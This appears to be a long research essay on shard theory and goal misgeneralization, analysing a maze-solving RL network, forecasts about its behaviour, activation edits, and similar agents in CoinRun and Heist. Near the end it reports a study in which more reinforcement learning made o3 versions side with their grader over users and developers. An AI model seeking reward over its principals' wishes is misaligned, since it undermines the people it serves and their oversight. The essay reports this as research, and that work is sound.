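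| the cheese is closer to the decision square in steps | 73% | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the decision square in a straight line | 70% | Unclear |
| the decision square is closer to the 5 × 5 region in a straight line | 40% | Unclear, since the sign depends on which other features the regression includes |

The commenter also thought it 40% likely that the number of steps matters only because a longer walk gives a randomly moving mouse more chances to go wrong. The hand-edited mazes are evidence against this, because lengthening the walk also changed the probability of the first move.

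These are good forecasts, apart from the 92%, which the regressions don't support if we take "controlling for the other factors" literally. The forecaster gave several contextual goals only a 20% chance, so the forecasts drew little on shard theory. Most of the other commenters also expected the position of the cheese relative to the top right to matter. Knowing where the cheese was during training is enough to predict this.

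Turner's team used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after controlling for walking distance, but two of the commenters expected this too. One of them, who had talked with the team, also guessed that walking distance wouldn't matter, which the results from the edited mazes contradict. Straight-line distance did not improve predictions on the second batch of runs.

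### How much cheese-seeking can an edit remove?

Another question was whether the team could edit the activations so that the mouse got the cheese less often but still reached the corner at least three-quarters as often as before.

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of a first move towards the cheese by 96%, mostly in favour of the move towards the corner. This isn't quite what the question asked, because a first move isn't the same as getting the cheese, but it probably settles the first three rows of this table:

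| Reduction in cheese-seeking | Spreading-search commenter | Earlier-version commenter | Heist researcher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 92% | 85% | 90% | Probably yes |
| At least 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% | Probably yes |
| At least 90% | 70% | 66% | 50% | Probably yes |
| At least 99% | 55% | 60% | 25% | Not shown |

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On the first three rows, the spreading-search commenter scores 0.04, the earlier-version commenter 0.06 and the Heist researcher 0.10. If the last row counts as a "no", the scores become 0.11, 0.13 and 0.09, and the Heist researcher moves from last to first. With so few questions, the ranking depends on how we treat a single unclear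 result.

All three thought a reduction of at least 70% was likely, although one of them strongly favoured a single objective. These views are compatible, because hiding the cheese would also stop a network with one objective from going to it. The questionnaire excluded trivial edits, such as copying in all the activations from the same maze with the cheese in the top right. Subtracting the cheese vector is almost as trivial if its main effect is to hide the cheese.

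### How far can an edit redirect the mouse?

The questionnaire also asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to "a range of maze destinations" in at least 75% of random mazes by editing a small share of the activations. If the team could edit at most 0.01% of activations, the forecast probabilities ranged from 1% (the Heist researcher) to 40% (the earlier-version commenter). With a 10% limit, they ranged from 25% to 90%. The commenter who had talked with the team gave a 75% chance that it wouldn't be possible at all.

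The team's smallest edit changed one of the 32,768 activations at the edited layer, or 0.003%, which is within all of these limits. Editing eleven activations changes 0.03%, which is over the strictest limit. It's unclear how many destinations count as a range, and the team didn't report the share of mazes in which the edits worked. If a few targets near the route to the corner are enough, the answer may well be yes, and every forecast for the 0.01% limit was too low. If the mouse has to reach targets anywhere in the maze, the answer is probably no, and the most pessimistic commenter did best.

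The commenter who treated small and large mazes separately set a clearer standard. They gave a 75% chance that the team, editing less than 10% of the activations, would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time. Turner roughly estimated success rates of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, so the forecast looks wrong about the top left and correct about the bottom right. The forecast also included a time limit, which Turner's estimates don't account for.

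That commenter also gave a 75% chance that the mouse would rarely find real cheese in those two corners. Betley later observed that the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in the bottom right of 25 × 25 mazes, which supports the prediction for one of the two corners.

### The forecasts that nobody can score

Turner promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, and *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* repeated the promise. The team doesn't appear to have published one. This is the biggest gap in the record, because the team's forecasts came most directly from shard theory.

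Turner has since said that, before seeing how the network behaved outside training, he predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right 5 × 5 region and search for cheese more strongly once there. The mouse always gets cheese in that region, which fits the second half of his prediction well. The first half is less accurate, because the mouse usually goes to the cheese when it has to choose between the cheese and the region. Several commenters made much the same prediction.

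The team also planned to publish a comparison of the network's value head with its policy, but this doesn't appear to have come out either. The questionnaire included a question about how often the mouse's most probable action leads to the square with the highest estimated future reward. One commenter gave a 65% chance that the value head and policy would agree at 95% or more of decision squares, while another gave 15%.

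Comparing the mouse's moves with the value head's estimates would have helped inform the debate over reward. If the mouse went to the corner while the value head rated the path to the cheese more highly, it would be acting against the network's own estimate of reward. Close agreement between the two would suggest that the value head had also learned to predict reward at the corner.

### Why the question about two sub-policies reveals so little

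The forecasts on two sub-policies ranged from 60% to 85%. The highest came from the Heist researcher, who also gave an 80% chance that the network planned for a single objective. These two numbers can be consistent because the question was about what the team would conclude, and a team looking for shards might describe a single planner that values both the cheese and the corner as two sub-policies. (The spreading-search commenter answered "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.)

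The Heist researcher's own numbers limit how much they should learn from the team's conclusion. The 85% has to be an average over the two possibilities:

0.85 = 0.80 × P(team concludes two | single objective) + 0.20 × P(team concludes two | no single objective).

Suppose the team was certain to conclude that there were two sub-policies if the network had no single objective. The last probability is then 1, and the first must be (0.85 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.81. After hearing that the team had found two sub-policies, the researcher's credence in a single objective should be

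0.80 × 0.8125 / 0.85 ≈ 0.76.

So the announcement should lower it from 80% to about 76%, or by less if the team might have missed sub-policies that were there. It also isn't clear that the announcement was made. The first results post said that the network's goals are "not some combination" of getting the cheese and going to the top right, but Turner later wrote that he thought the team had found shards.

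A prediction about straight-line distance can better distinguish shard theory from the simple fixed-value account. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a clear effect had an 80% chance under shard theory and a 10% chance under the fixed-value account. Someone evenly split between the two would then become 89% confident in shard theory after seeing a clear effect. This is why it matters that the evidence for the effect is so weak.

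A commenter on the questionnaire suggested that forecasters write down what they would expect if an assumption held and if it didn't. Otherwise, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can keep a favourite assumption and blame something else.

Fabien Roger raised a more basic problem in a reply to an earlier post about how shards might form in people. He compared that account to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose value head estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace the value head with a bunch of shards, and he doubted that this led to any predictions that didn't already follow from the value head being a neural network. The maze forecasts do little to resolve his doubt, since people with very different views of the network's goals made similar predictions about its behaviour.

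### Did the maze refute selection for reward?

Turner's strongest claim of predictive success is against the view that training selects very hard for reward and that the network's built-in biases only break ties.

For the *n* = 1 network, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward, so biases could favour either. For the *n* = 5 network, going to the corner earns less, because a mouse that only wanted to reach the corner would miss cheese down a side branch. Strong selection should have removed any attraction to the corner, but the network is still attracted to it. Turner concludes that not all of the network's goals maximize reward on their own, and that this refutes extremely confident versions of the view.

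The usual reply is that hardly anyone believed those versions. The forecasts support this, since all six commenters who described the mouse's behaviour expected the corner to still attract it somewhat. But readers of a post about shard theory aren't a representative sample, and people may talk about training in a way that implies strong selection even if they don't predict it when asked.

The argument also depends on applying selection to each goal separately. PPO adjusts the whole network, and the whole network gets the cheese in nearly every training episode. A mouse that walks towards the corner until it is near the cheese and then turns to get it can collect almost all the reward. Someone who thinks training selects whole policies for their reward can therefore easily accept the maze result.

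In a separate debate, Turner criticized the assumption that a trained network has a goal drawn at random from all those compatible with its training rewards. One such goal would be to get cheese in the training region and go to the bottom-left square whenever the cheese is anywhere else. Most compatible goals are about this arbitrary, so under this assumption, the mouse's actual behavior would be very unlikely. Turner proposed instead that networks develop motivations related to obvious correlates of past reward, which makes the cheese and the top right natural candidates.

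Another researcher objected that the mouse could still be acting optimally for some reward function. Turner agreed that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, but argued that this doesn't help predict it. The researcher defending the assumption accepted that it couldn't predict behaviour in new situations by itself, but said its purpose was to predict a tendency to seek power.

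Turner's alternative clearly predicts the results better than a random draw does, but a random draw is easy to beat. Anyone who added a preference for simple goals to it would also expect the cheese and the corner to matter, and could include both in a single objective.

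## Could something simpler than several goals explain the behaviour?

Several simpler explanations are still possible. The regressions are strong evidence against the idea that the mouse puts fixed values on the cheese and the corner and discounts both by walking distance, but a slightly more complicated single objective might explain the behaviour as well as several goals do. A leftover habit or narrow training could also explain the mouse's attraction to the corner, although a shard theorist could accept either explanation. Training a different kind of agent on the same mazes would be the most useful next experiment, but nobody appears to have published one.

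### A single objective with discounting

A fixed-value agent should treat these two mazes alike:

```
      Maze A                  Maze B
. # . . . . . . T       . # . . . . . . T
. # . # . # . # .       . # . # . # . # .
. # . # . # . # .       . # . # . # . # .
. # # # # # . # .       . # # # # # . # .
. # . . . . . # .       . # C # . . . # .
. # . # # # # # .       . # . # . # # # .
. # . # C # . . .       . # . # . # . . .
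. # . # . # # # .       . # . # . # # # .
M . D . . # . . .       M . D . . # . . .
```

In both mazes, the cheese is 4 steps from the decision square and the corner is 14 steps away. The cheese is also 7.2 squares from the corner in a straight line, and outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. But the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is 2.8 squares in maze A and 4 in maze B.

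With a discount factor of γ per step, the agent takes the cheese if

cheese value × γ⁴ > corner value × γ¹⁴.

At the training value of γ = 0.999, this holds unless the corner is worth at least 1% more than the cheese. At γ = 0.9, the corner would have to be worth 2.9 times as much. Whatever γ is, the agent makes the same choice in both mazes, so a network that clearly preferred the cheese in A would refute this account. (The way to the cheese starts to the right in A and upwards in B. An experimenter should therefore also flip both mazes along the diagonal from M to T, to cancel out any general preference for one direction.)

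The regressions provide only weak evidence for such a preference, but the fixed-value account also conflicts with a much stronger result. When Grietzer and Turner added a fourth feature, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, their regression controlled for both walking distances in the formula. Those distances' coefficients have the signs that discounting predicts, since the mouse takes the cheese more often when the cheese is a short walk away and the corner is a long one. But the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, which is not in the formula, still had the largest coefficient, at −2.181.

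Grietzer and Turner therefore offered a substitute objective. Their imagined agent

- receives some value on every turn, and more of it when it is closer to the top right
- gets a fixed bonus for standing on the cheese's square
- doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game
- discounts later value.

For example, suppose there is no discounting and a turn spent *d* squares from the corner is worth 1 / (1 + *d*). Fetching cheese four steps off the route takes eight turns, which would be worth 8 if the agent spent them at the corner instead. If the detour is about 3 squares from the corner, those turns are worth about 2, so the agent loses about 6 by taking it. If the detour is about 15 squares away, they are worth about 0.5, and the agent loses about 7.5. An agent that values the cheese at 7 will fetch it in the first case and ignore it in the second. It will also ignore cheese near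 the corner if the detour is twice as long, because it would then lose about 12.

So one objective can reproduce both of the well-supported effects, but not the weak one. The same formula gives a detour penalty of 7.17 in maze A and 7.15 in maze B, so this agent should seek the cheese very slightly more in B, whereas shard theory predicts more cheese-seeking in A.

Grietzer and Turner doubted that such models would fit the data, but thought they deserved a fair test. Nobody appears to have tested them, although it shouldn't be hard. The objective needs only a value for the cheese, a discount factor and some randomness in the agent's moves. A researcher could fit those numbers to the 5,239 recorded runs and compare the model's accuracy with the three-feature regression's 82.4%.

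Turner and colleagues also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves. The regressions can't show this because they use one outcome per maze, but the arrow diagrams cover every square. A fixed-value agent that sets off from D towards the cheese never turns back, since each step brings it closer to the cheese and takes it farther from the corner. If the network's most probable move at D were towards the cheese, and its most probable move one square later were back to D, no choice of fixed values could explain those two moves. They show a maze where the mouse gets within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the corner. But the game picks moves at random from the network's probabilities, so a single run like this could be due to chance.

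Grietzer and Turner think it is clear that no reasonable utility function describes the network perfectly, and they ask which description is the best approximation. If the mouse turns out to be consistent, they expect shards to describe it more compactly than a utility function with a strange mixture of distances. But the substitute objective is already fairly compact, so it is far from settled whether shards would be more compact.

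### Did the edits change a belief or a goal?

Retargeting may change the network's representation of the cheese's location without changing its goal. A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why the team called channel 55 part of a "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could simply encode a belief about the cheese's location. Such a belief should change when someone moves the cheese, and channel 55 does change.

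Grietzer replied by describing each cheese-tracking channel as a perceptual gate to its own slightly different computation for pursuing cheese.

Turner's definition of motivation covers such beliefs. He replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves. He expected researchers to find this weird the first few times they saw it, and to wonder where the motivation really was. Learning to move between the two levels of description was possibly what he most wished he could get people to do.

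The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simple operations, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. Editing the beliefs of a smart agent that makes complicated plans won't reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket or petting all the cats. Editing other parts of the agent might, and the commenter would call those parts its values. A utility function is the classic example, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

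Turner agreed with this too. He didn't think retargeting was a practical way to control very advanced AI. He said the work excited him mainly as a way to understand how learned motivations are structured, and so how to design training that produces the desired ones.

The commenter's reading of channel 55 seems more natural, because at this layer the network can't yet compare the cheese with a distant corner. Grietzer's reply would answer the objection if the channels do start different computations, but there is little evidence that they do.

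Further training could test this, because a belief about the cheese's location should be just as useful to a mouse that avoids cheese. An experimenter could freeze the first half of the network, penalize the mouse for touching the cheese until it learns to keep away, and then set channel 55 to +5.5 at some square. If the mouse avoids that square, the channel carries a location and the later layers determine how the mouse responds. If the mouse still approaches, the channel is more closely tied to pursuit than the commenter thought.

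Even if the commenter is right, their explanation covers only the edits. It doesn't explain why the unedited mouse goes to the cheese in one maze and ignores it in another. Explaining that would also require a single objective or one of the explanations below.

### Directional habits

The mouse might have no targets. It might just have learned to go up and right, and to turn towards nearby cheese. Betley's directional channels fit this idea, and so do the mazes where the mouse settles on the right-hand side, far below the corner.

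To explain the behaviour, the habits would have to depend on how distant corridors connect. In mazes A and B, everything within two squares of D is the same, but the way to the corner starts upwards in A and to the right in B. A habit that responds only to the mouse's immediate surroundings would produce the same move in both. Trim and Grayston's mouse also went left when that led closer to the top right. A habit that changes with the route to a place is hard to distinguish from pursuit of that place.

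Shard theory doesn't clearly predict whether an agent will learn one general tendency or several separate shards. A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post proposed training an agent with cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right 5 × 5 squares, and asked where it would go when it missed the cheese. Turner's first guess was that it would go far to the right and end up either high or low. He didn't know whether it would learn a general tendency to go right or a separate shard for each corner, but he leaned towards the general tendency.

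Researchers could test whether the trained agent has a habit of going right or pursues the corners by putting it in mazes without cheese where the middle of the right-hand edge is easy to reach and both corners require a detour to the left. An agent with the habit should often stop at the edge, while one that pursues the corners should make the detour.

### Failures of perception or navigation

Perhaps the network pursues only cheese, but is worse at finding it outside the region where it appeared during training and falls back on heading for that region.

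One reader was surprised that the cheese's distance from the corner matters so much, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. A filter that detects cheese in the top right should also detect it in the bottom left. The team replied with heatmaps of 10,000 random mazes with decision squares, showing how often the mouse finds the cheese at each position relative to the corner. The mouse always found cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares and found it clearly less often farther away, though the decline wasn't linear. The 5 × 5 block with the fewest mazes had only 35, so its success rate could easily be off by eight percentage points. The team noted that the heatmaps don't show what causes the decline.

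Turner thought the reader's argument was too broad. If shared filters made it surprising that distance matters, they should also make it surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right, or that it behaves differently in a dead end than in a long corridor. The network's design supports his objection, because the fully connected layers have separate weights for every position and can learn to respond to a cheese signal in the top right while ignoring the same signal in the bottom left.

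The cheese-tracking channels work all over the maze, so the early layers don't seem to fail. The probes also suggest that the cheese usually affects even the policy head's outputs. If the network loses information about distant cheese, it probably does so near its final layers, and only partly.

Poor navigation is a more promising explanation for the effect of walking distance. To choose the correct exit at a decision square, the network has to identify which corridor leads to the cheese. It has a fixed number of layers, and most of them move information only a short distance. It may therefore fail to trace a longer or more winding route, and could fall back on going to the top right. This would explain why lengthening the walk reduces the probability of the first move towards the cheese, without assuming any discounting or competing goal.

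Difficulty with complicated routes can't explain why the mouse ignores cheese only two squares off its path near the start, because the route to that cheese is very simple. Either the network's later layers barely respond to cheese there, or they respond and something else outweighs that response.

Deleting the cheese in such mazes would help to distinguish the two. If the action probabilities at the decision square stay the same, the network was not responding to the cheese there. If the probability of moving towards the cheese's old position drops from, say, 30% to 2%, the cheese was attracting the mouse but something else outweighed it. The team's maze editor made this easy to try, but they don't report how many ignored cheeses still had an effect.

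### A habit that training didn't remove

The attraction to the corner may, as Betley guessed, be left over from early training. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, helps to show how such a habit could survive. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = covariance between the trait and *w*,

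where *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of each action.

Suppose that early in training the mouse moves towards the corner half the time at some junction. If training multiplies the probability of that move by 1.2 and of the alternatives by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the mouse now moves towards the corner 60% of the time. Once the mouse gets the cheese in every episode whatever it does at this junction, *w* is close to 1 for every move, so the covariance is close to zero and training neither strengthens nor removes the habit.

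Training can change how common a trait is even if the reward function doesn't include that trait. In simulations with a small table of action probabilities, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the reward function the same and varied how strongly a trait correlated with the rewarded quality. Traits with a positive correlation became more common, and those with a negative correlation became rarer. For the mouse, moving towards the top right would be a positively correlated trait.

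Whether training removes a habit also depends on how often the agent succeeds by departing from it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied pre-trained models in a game where a familiar tool, a key, usually works but the agent sometimes has to switch to another. Training moved the agent's decisions towards the better choice in all six set-ups, even though the agent had used the key in most of the rewarded games. It closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When successful switches were rare, however, training strengthened the preference for the key, and the agent did worse than it would have without training.

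The *n* = 2 maze network fits this pattern. Squares with two odd coordinates are always walls, so in training its cheese could only be in the corner or right next to it. A mouse that walked to the corner missed the cheese only when the corner had two open neighbours and the cheese was on the one it hadn't come through. This could happen in at most a third of episodes, and even then the cheese was one step away. The *n* = 2 network rarely detours for cheese elsewhere. The *n* = 5 network was trained with far more cheese down side branches, and it pursues cheese in most mazes. The models and games are very different, though, so the similarity is only suggestive.

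The *n* = 5 network had mastered its task, with near-perfect success in training, but its attraction to the corner might not have lasted through another 200 million steps, because its behaviour outside the training region could keep changing without affecting the reward.

In the first results post, the team said they hoped to release Mini's visualizations of how the network's abilities develop during training. These might have shown whether the corner habit came first, but the team don't appear to have released them. Even if Betley is right, a leftover habit that still influences the mouse in some situations is a shard by the usual definition. His account explains how a second shard could arise and persist, and challenges only the idea that the mouse has settled goals that further training would not change.

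### A weak learner and the DreamerV3 challenge

Another possibility is that a better learner, trained in the same mazes, would simply find the cheese. In the comments on the statistics post, the commenter who proposed the two-corner experiment asked whether a larger network with a different design could learn an explicit shortest-path algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A*. The commenter predicted that as agents improve, a single goal would come to describe them more accurately than a collection of shards, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability.

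Turner considered the maze network strong enough for its task. He cited a smaller version that did just as well in training and the misses he had seen even from the *n* = 15 network. He offered to bet against the commenter's prediction. He also objected to the contrast, because an agent made of shards can choose actions by their predicted consequences without searching for the best way to achieve one fixed objective.

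The commenter then proposed DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains three networks. One predicts how the environment changes, one estimates future reward, and one chooses actions using the first network's internal state. DreamerV3 doesn't run a hand-coded search while playing. The commenter expected it to learn the maze task faster than the original network and then find randomly placed cheese more often.

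| DreamerV3's success with randomly placed cheese | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | Expected it | Wouldn't be surprised |
| Above 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| Above 99% | About 20% likely | Would be very surprised |

Turner offered to read more about the algorithm and give numerical odds if he and the commenter disagreed enough to bet, but no bet appears to have followed. They agreed on more than the table suggests, as both expected DreamerV3 to learn faster and thought researchers could probably still find a cheese vector and retarget the agent. The commenter expected most of the behavioural statistics to change because the agent would miss the cheese much less often, and wondered whether its remaining failures would match those of the original network.

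The code for DreamerV3 and the maze task was already public, and the commenter offered a small bounty for running the experiment, but nobody appears to have published a result.

A success rate of 95% would show that the attraction to the corner depends on the learner as well as on where the cheese was in training, but not that the original network has a single goal. Both agents would have had the same training schedule, so this result would count against shard theory's claim that the schedule allows us to predict an agent's goals. A success rate near 70% would suggest that the maze results apply to more than one kind of network.

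Turner said in this exchange that he thought the maze network could hardly have learned an explicit search algorithm, because such algorithms are "very awkward to represent in deep conv nets". If he was right, finding no planner in this network is little evidence about whether training would produce one in a network that could represent it. (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan found in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2026) that agents with memory can develop a form of planning.) But the network could approximately pursue a single objective through learned shortcuts, without explicit search, so Turner's concession weakens the case against a planner more than the case against a single objective.

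### Narrow training

Another reader thought the simplicity of the training task more likely explained the behaviour than the size of the network. The DreamerV3 commenter similarly predicted that even slight changes to the training would produce an agent that almost always gets the cheese. With cheese in both right-hand corners, the commenter expected a success rate well above 69%, and higher than the *n* = 6 network's.

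Turner disagreed about many slight changes, citing the *n* = 15 network. The commenter also suggested keeping 25 possible cheese squares but scattering them across the maze instead of grouping them in one corner. Turner thought there was a good chance this would produce an agent that pursues cheese more or less everywhere.

This agreement suggests that the location of the training cheese matters more than the number of squares it can occupy. Shard theory would also predict this, because going to the top right would no longer be a reliable step towards reward if the cheese were scattered. Narrow training is therefore a reason to doubt that the maze result applies to agents with more varied experience, but little reason to prefer a different explanation of the maze network.

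Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general treatment. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

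A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training makes 100 updates, and each one multiplies the weight of whatever strategy earned the reward by 1.1. With one environment, a local habit and a general strategy both get 100 updates, so whichever started with more weight stays ahead. With ten environments, each local habit gets only 10 updates while the general strategy still gets 100. The general strategy's weight then grows by 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, times as much as each habit's, so it can end up stronger even if it started a thousand times weaker.

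In the maze, going to the corner is the local habit and going to the cheese is the general strategy. This supports the commenter's view that more varied training would produce a better cheese-finder, and it fits the rise in success from the *n* = 1 network to the *n* = 15 network. It also suggests that broadly trained agents may have fewer habits tied to particular situations than the mouse.

Van der Weij and colleagues have in mind a general strategy of seeking reward itself. A toy model called *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training. The maze network is a poor test of this hypothesis because it never observes its reward and every maze rewards the same thing.

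Tests on language models have had mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. But the effect did not appear in a similar test of Olmo 3, an open model, by vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

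## Do other game-playing agents show the same pattern?

Agents in several other games also pursue things that only coincided with reward during training, and some change targets with the situation. Most of this behaviour would also fit a single objective that values several things. Networks that play Sokoban and chess can plan ahead, which is evidence against the idea that a trained agent is just a bundle of reflexes, but not against shard theory. None of these studies was designed to test shard theory, and they often lack the comparison a shard theorist would want.

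### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agent may still have been slightly attracted to the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers measured how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that.

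Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level. The maze network with *n* = 5 still misses much of the cheese after a similar change. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent passes near the coin on its way to the end, whereas the mouse often has to leave its route to reach the cheese.

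Langosco and colleagues also compared the policy with the value head. The value head's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In one episode they plotted, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. When they made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. An agent that sought the states with the highest value estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

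So the policy had learned something like "move right", while the value head had learned something like "be at the wall". This is a reason not to infer an agent's goals from its value head. It isn't evidence that the policy has several goals, because the value head isn't used to choose actions after training.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, edited a CoinRun network by hand. They identified features in the third of its five convolutional layers that detected particular objects, and changed the network's weights to blind it to one kind of hazard at a time. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard:

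| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were precise. The extra collisions with enemies moving right are unsurprising, since enemies can turn round. But the first edit caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as truly invisible buzzsaws did, and the researchers couldn't raise that figure above about 50% without damaging other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the maze network seems to have ways of finding cheese outside the eleven channels.

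Shard theory's third claim requires that an experimenter can alter parts of an agent's motivation separately. Here, the agent nearly stopped avoiding one hazard in some levels, while the rest of its behaviour stayed intact. However, an agent whose only objective was reaching the coin would also run into a saw it couldn't see. The cheese vector has the same ambiguity.

Hilton and colleagues also found that such features are much harder to identify in narrowly trained agents. On average, two researchers judged that about 20% of the features made sense in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The scoring was subjective, and the researchers were only partly blind to which network was which. Still, the result suggests that failing to find neat circuits in a narrowly trained agent would be weak evidence that it has no separate goals.

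### Hoarding keys

Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests is closer to the choice between cheese and corner, because it contains two kinds of object an agent might pursue. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Collecting every key was a good strategy in training, where there were twice as many chests as keys, but the test reversed that ratio.

The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the top-right corner of the screen.

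A shard theorist could describe this as two tendencies, one triggered by seeing a key and the other by a chest when the agent holds a key. Langosco and colleagues describe it as a single objective, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* specifies a similar objective, with a reward for each key as well as each chest. An agent with this objective behaves much like one that seeks only chests when a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours for surplus keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

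The hoarding therefore fits both accounts. Chasing the displayed keys looks more like a crude reaction to anything key-shaped, but an agent that valued keys would also chase them if it mistook the display for part of the maze.

### Heist: the blue key first, even without locks

In the original version of Heist, a level has up to three keys, and the agent has to use the blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks before it can reach a gem. The thesis project described in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* trained a small convolutional network on this game for about 800 million steps, then placed it in a cross-shaped maze where each arm held one of the three keys or the gem. There were no locks, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

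This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the agent plans only to get the gem and correctly models what keys do. The agent either values keys for their own sake or follows the order it learned, even when the reason for that order no longer applies.

The project also found a mechanism that changes the target as the game progresses. In the last convolutional layer, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

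If the agent uses these values to tell which stage of the game it is in, raising them all should make it skip ahead. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time, which this explanation doesn't predict. The project's write-up suggests a possible "wraparound effect", but that term barely explains the result. The offsets also push the activations outside their normal range, so they may change the agent's behavior for some other reason.

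A second test used more ordinary activation values, setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although the maze hadn't changed. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever objects they contained, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These channels therefore seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects.

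The Heist agent's behaviour supports shard theory's first claim, since the stage of the game determines which object the agent pursues. It fits the third claim less well. The same channels respond to all four objects at different strengths, and in T-shaped mazes their activity over time was almost identical for every object, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in the last two convolutional layers. Experimenters found no separate "green key circuit" that they could switch off. A single objective of collecting everything in a fixed order would also explain most of the behaviour, because the order never varied in training. Training an agent on levels where a visible cue determined the order would show whether it can learn to rank the objects differently in different situations.

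### The preferences of 298 maze agents

The largest recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compares 298 agents that Brown and Young trained to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward.

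Brown and Young then had each agent choose between two objects, in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, to test whether its choices were coherent. They scored every object and predicted each choice with the same formula as the logistic regressions on the mouse, using the difference between the two scores as the logit.

If an agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C even more reliably. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this, since most of the objects were new to the agents.

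Each preference is an average over 100 random mazes, which hides any effect of the situation. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a single objective with a fixed value for each object than it first appears. Suppose an agent takes the cross whenever it is within five steps and the ring otherwise. Over many mazes it might take the cross 60% of the time, and the test would record a mild, coherent preference for crosses. Averaging would hide the maze network's dependence on distance in the same way.

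The results on training history are more useful for shard theory. Agents kept much of their attraction to the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. These results make Betley's guess about the mouse more plausible because they show that an early goal can survive later training that no longer rewards it.

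To predict these effects, Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the weights on its features. Training on an object raises those weights until its value reaches a target. Here is a simplified version with a target of 2 and all weights starting at 0:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
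| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more, split between "red" and "cross". The agent therefore ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, even though it trained on crosses last.

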